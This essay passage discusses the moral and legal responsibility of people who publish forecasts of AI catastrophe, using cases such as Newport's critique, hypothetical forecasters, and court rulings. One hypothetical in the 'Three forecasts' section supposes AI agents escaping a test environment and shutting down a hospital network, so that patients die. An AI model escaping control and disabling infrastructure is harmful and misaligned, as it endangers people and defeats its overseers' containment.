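In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport accuses AI companies of "doom trolling". He compares them to Ford announcing that its trucks may soon burst into flames, but that it can do nothing while less cautious manufacturers exist. If AI companies believe their warnings, he argues, they should stop work at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't, he says, they are making millions of people anxious for the benefit of a few shareholders.

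Newport leaves out a third possibility, that a company might sincerely believe AI is dangerous and would be more dangerous if left to less careful rivals. Ford could end the risk from its own trucks by not selling them, but an AI company that stopped might not make anyone safer. This position is coherent, though every company in a race can claim it. Even if it justifies carrying on, the company is still choosing to add to a danger that people fear, and it owes them more than an announcement.

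Newport's remedy could also make things worse. He wants companies to explain the benefits of their products, justify the costs and say they don't intend to cause existential damage. A company that followed this advice while privately believing in the danger would be hiding it. One reader replied that fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their business posed grave risks and worked hard to conceal them. If companies believe their products could cause a catastrophe, the public is better off knowing, even if that frightens people.

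Some forecasters share responsibility with the builders. Salon (2024) argues that the people who warn most loudly about AI did more than anyone to start the race to build it, by popularising the idea of AGI and later going to work for the leading companies. It is hard to prove that they did more than anyone, but some forecasters have also been builders. Coxon spent three years training the kind of AI he now warns about, and Hubinger still works for a company that builds it, so neither can pass all the responsibility for people's fear to his employer.

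### Three forecasts

How much blame a speaker deserves depends partly on whether they could have foreseen the harm, whether the evidence supported their claim, and whether they corrected it when they learned more.

Suppose a researcher forecasts a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within a decade, and publishes it with her reasons and a summary of what other experts think. The forecast reaches 100 million people, and one in 10,000 of them, or 10,000 people, become seriously distressed. She could have foreseen that some people in such a large audience would suffer. But the evidence supports what she wrote, and when new tests look reassuring, she lowers her estimate where the same people can see it. She has done nothing wrong, even if no catastrophe happens. The harm is still real, and it is a reason to put advice for worried readers next to the forecast.

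Suppose an influencer who privately puts the risk at 20% tells his followers that AI will definitely kill them by 2030, because certainty gets more views. Some of them empty their pension accounts. He could easily have foreseen this, he had no evidence for certainty, and he never corrects the claim because it still earns him money. He was at fault when he posted it, and he would still be at fault if AI did kill everyone, since he claimed to know something he didn't. A speaker who is sincerely certain isn't lying, but he may still be careless if he has ignored obvious reasons for doubt.

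In the third case, a famous computer scientist assures the public that dangerous AI is science fiction and that nobody needs to prepare. A hospital manager believes him and cancels a plan to keep the wards running without computers. Two years later, AI agents escape from a company's test environment and shut down the hospital's network, and patients die. The scientist couldn't have predicted this particular attack, but he could have foreseen that people would drop precautions if he told them there was no danger. He also had no evidence to justify such an unqualified claim. If he had seen smaller escapes in the meantime and repeated his assurance anyway, he would be more to blame. The manager and the company would also be at fault.

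Judging experts by outcomes would usually excuse a scientist who wrongly dismissed a risk. If the true risk of a catastrophe is 10%, a researcher who carefully reported that risk will look foolish nine times out of ten, while someone who said there was no risk will look wise. Experts who care about their reputations would soon learn to say nothing, or to reassure people whatever the evidence.

### Why courts rarely get involved

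Someone who sued over a frightening forecast would usually have to show that the speaker owed them a duty of care, was careless, and caused a kind of harm the courts recognise. Ordinary fear often doesn't count. In England, for example, a claim for mental harm caused by negligence generally requires a recognised psychiatric illness. It would also be hard to prove that one forecast caused the illness, or that a 10% forecast was wrong. The courts upheld the L'Aquila conviction only for deaths where they had evidence that particular people had relied on an official's words.

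American courts are also reluctant to punish speech. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. The judges held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. If people can't recover damages for a mistake like that, they are unlikely to recover them for a mistaken opinion about the future.

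The rules are stricter for companies selling shares. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a share-offering document isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can be unlawfully misleading if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for the opinion. This is a sensible standard for AI forecasts in general, though the courts don't apply it to most of them.

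### What is owed afterwards?

Courts rarely require anything of forecasters after a failure, so most of what forecasters owe is a matter of conscience. Williams thought that even a faultless driver who had killed a child should feel something different from a bystander's sadness, and might want to make amends. He called this feeling agent-regret. The philosopher Susan Wolf goes further and treats it as a virtue, a little like generosity, to take responsibility for the consequences of your actions even when justice doesn't require it.

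Critics object that if it is right for the driver to blame himself more after a death, he must be more to blame. But Michael Zimmerman argues that a person can be responsible for more things than someone else without being more to blame. Farid can therefore accept that his article frightened people, and want to help them, without believing he was wrong to publish it.

He owes it to his readers to acknowledge that the catastrophe didn't happen, even though he always thought this was the likelier outcome, and to explain what he expected to see along the way, which of those things happened, and whether he now thinks 10% was too high. He can say he is sorry that people suffered. But he shouldn't apologise for giving the warning, because that would suggest that careful experts ought to have kept quiet.

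The influencer owes an apology to the followers who heard his claim. He should tell them which part was false and that he didn't believe it, and he should do so where they will see it, not in an interview that few of them will read. The computer scientist owes the same to the people he reassured. It isn't enough for either to say that nobody could have known, since both spoke as if they knew.

Some people will need practical help as well. The more specific the sacrifice a speaker asked for, the more the speaker owes the people who made it. A campaign group that urged students to leave university should help them get back in, and an influencer who told people to spend their savings should give up what he earned from the posts. AI companies could pay for independent research into the distress and services to treat it, as long as they have no say in what the researchers and therapists tell people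 about AI.

All of this could come very late. Hubinger's forecast runs until September 2036, and by then many of the people it frightened will have stopped following the subject. Anyone who publishes a ten-year forecast could promise in the same post to report back on a set date each year. Readers would then at least know when to look for an update.
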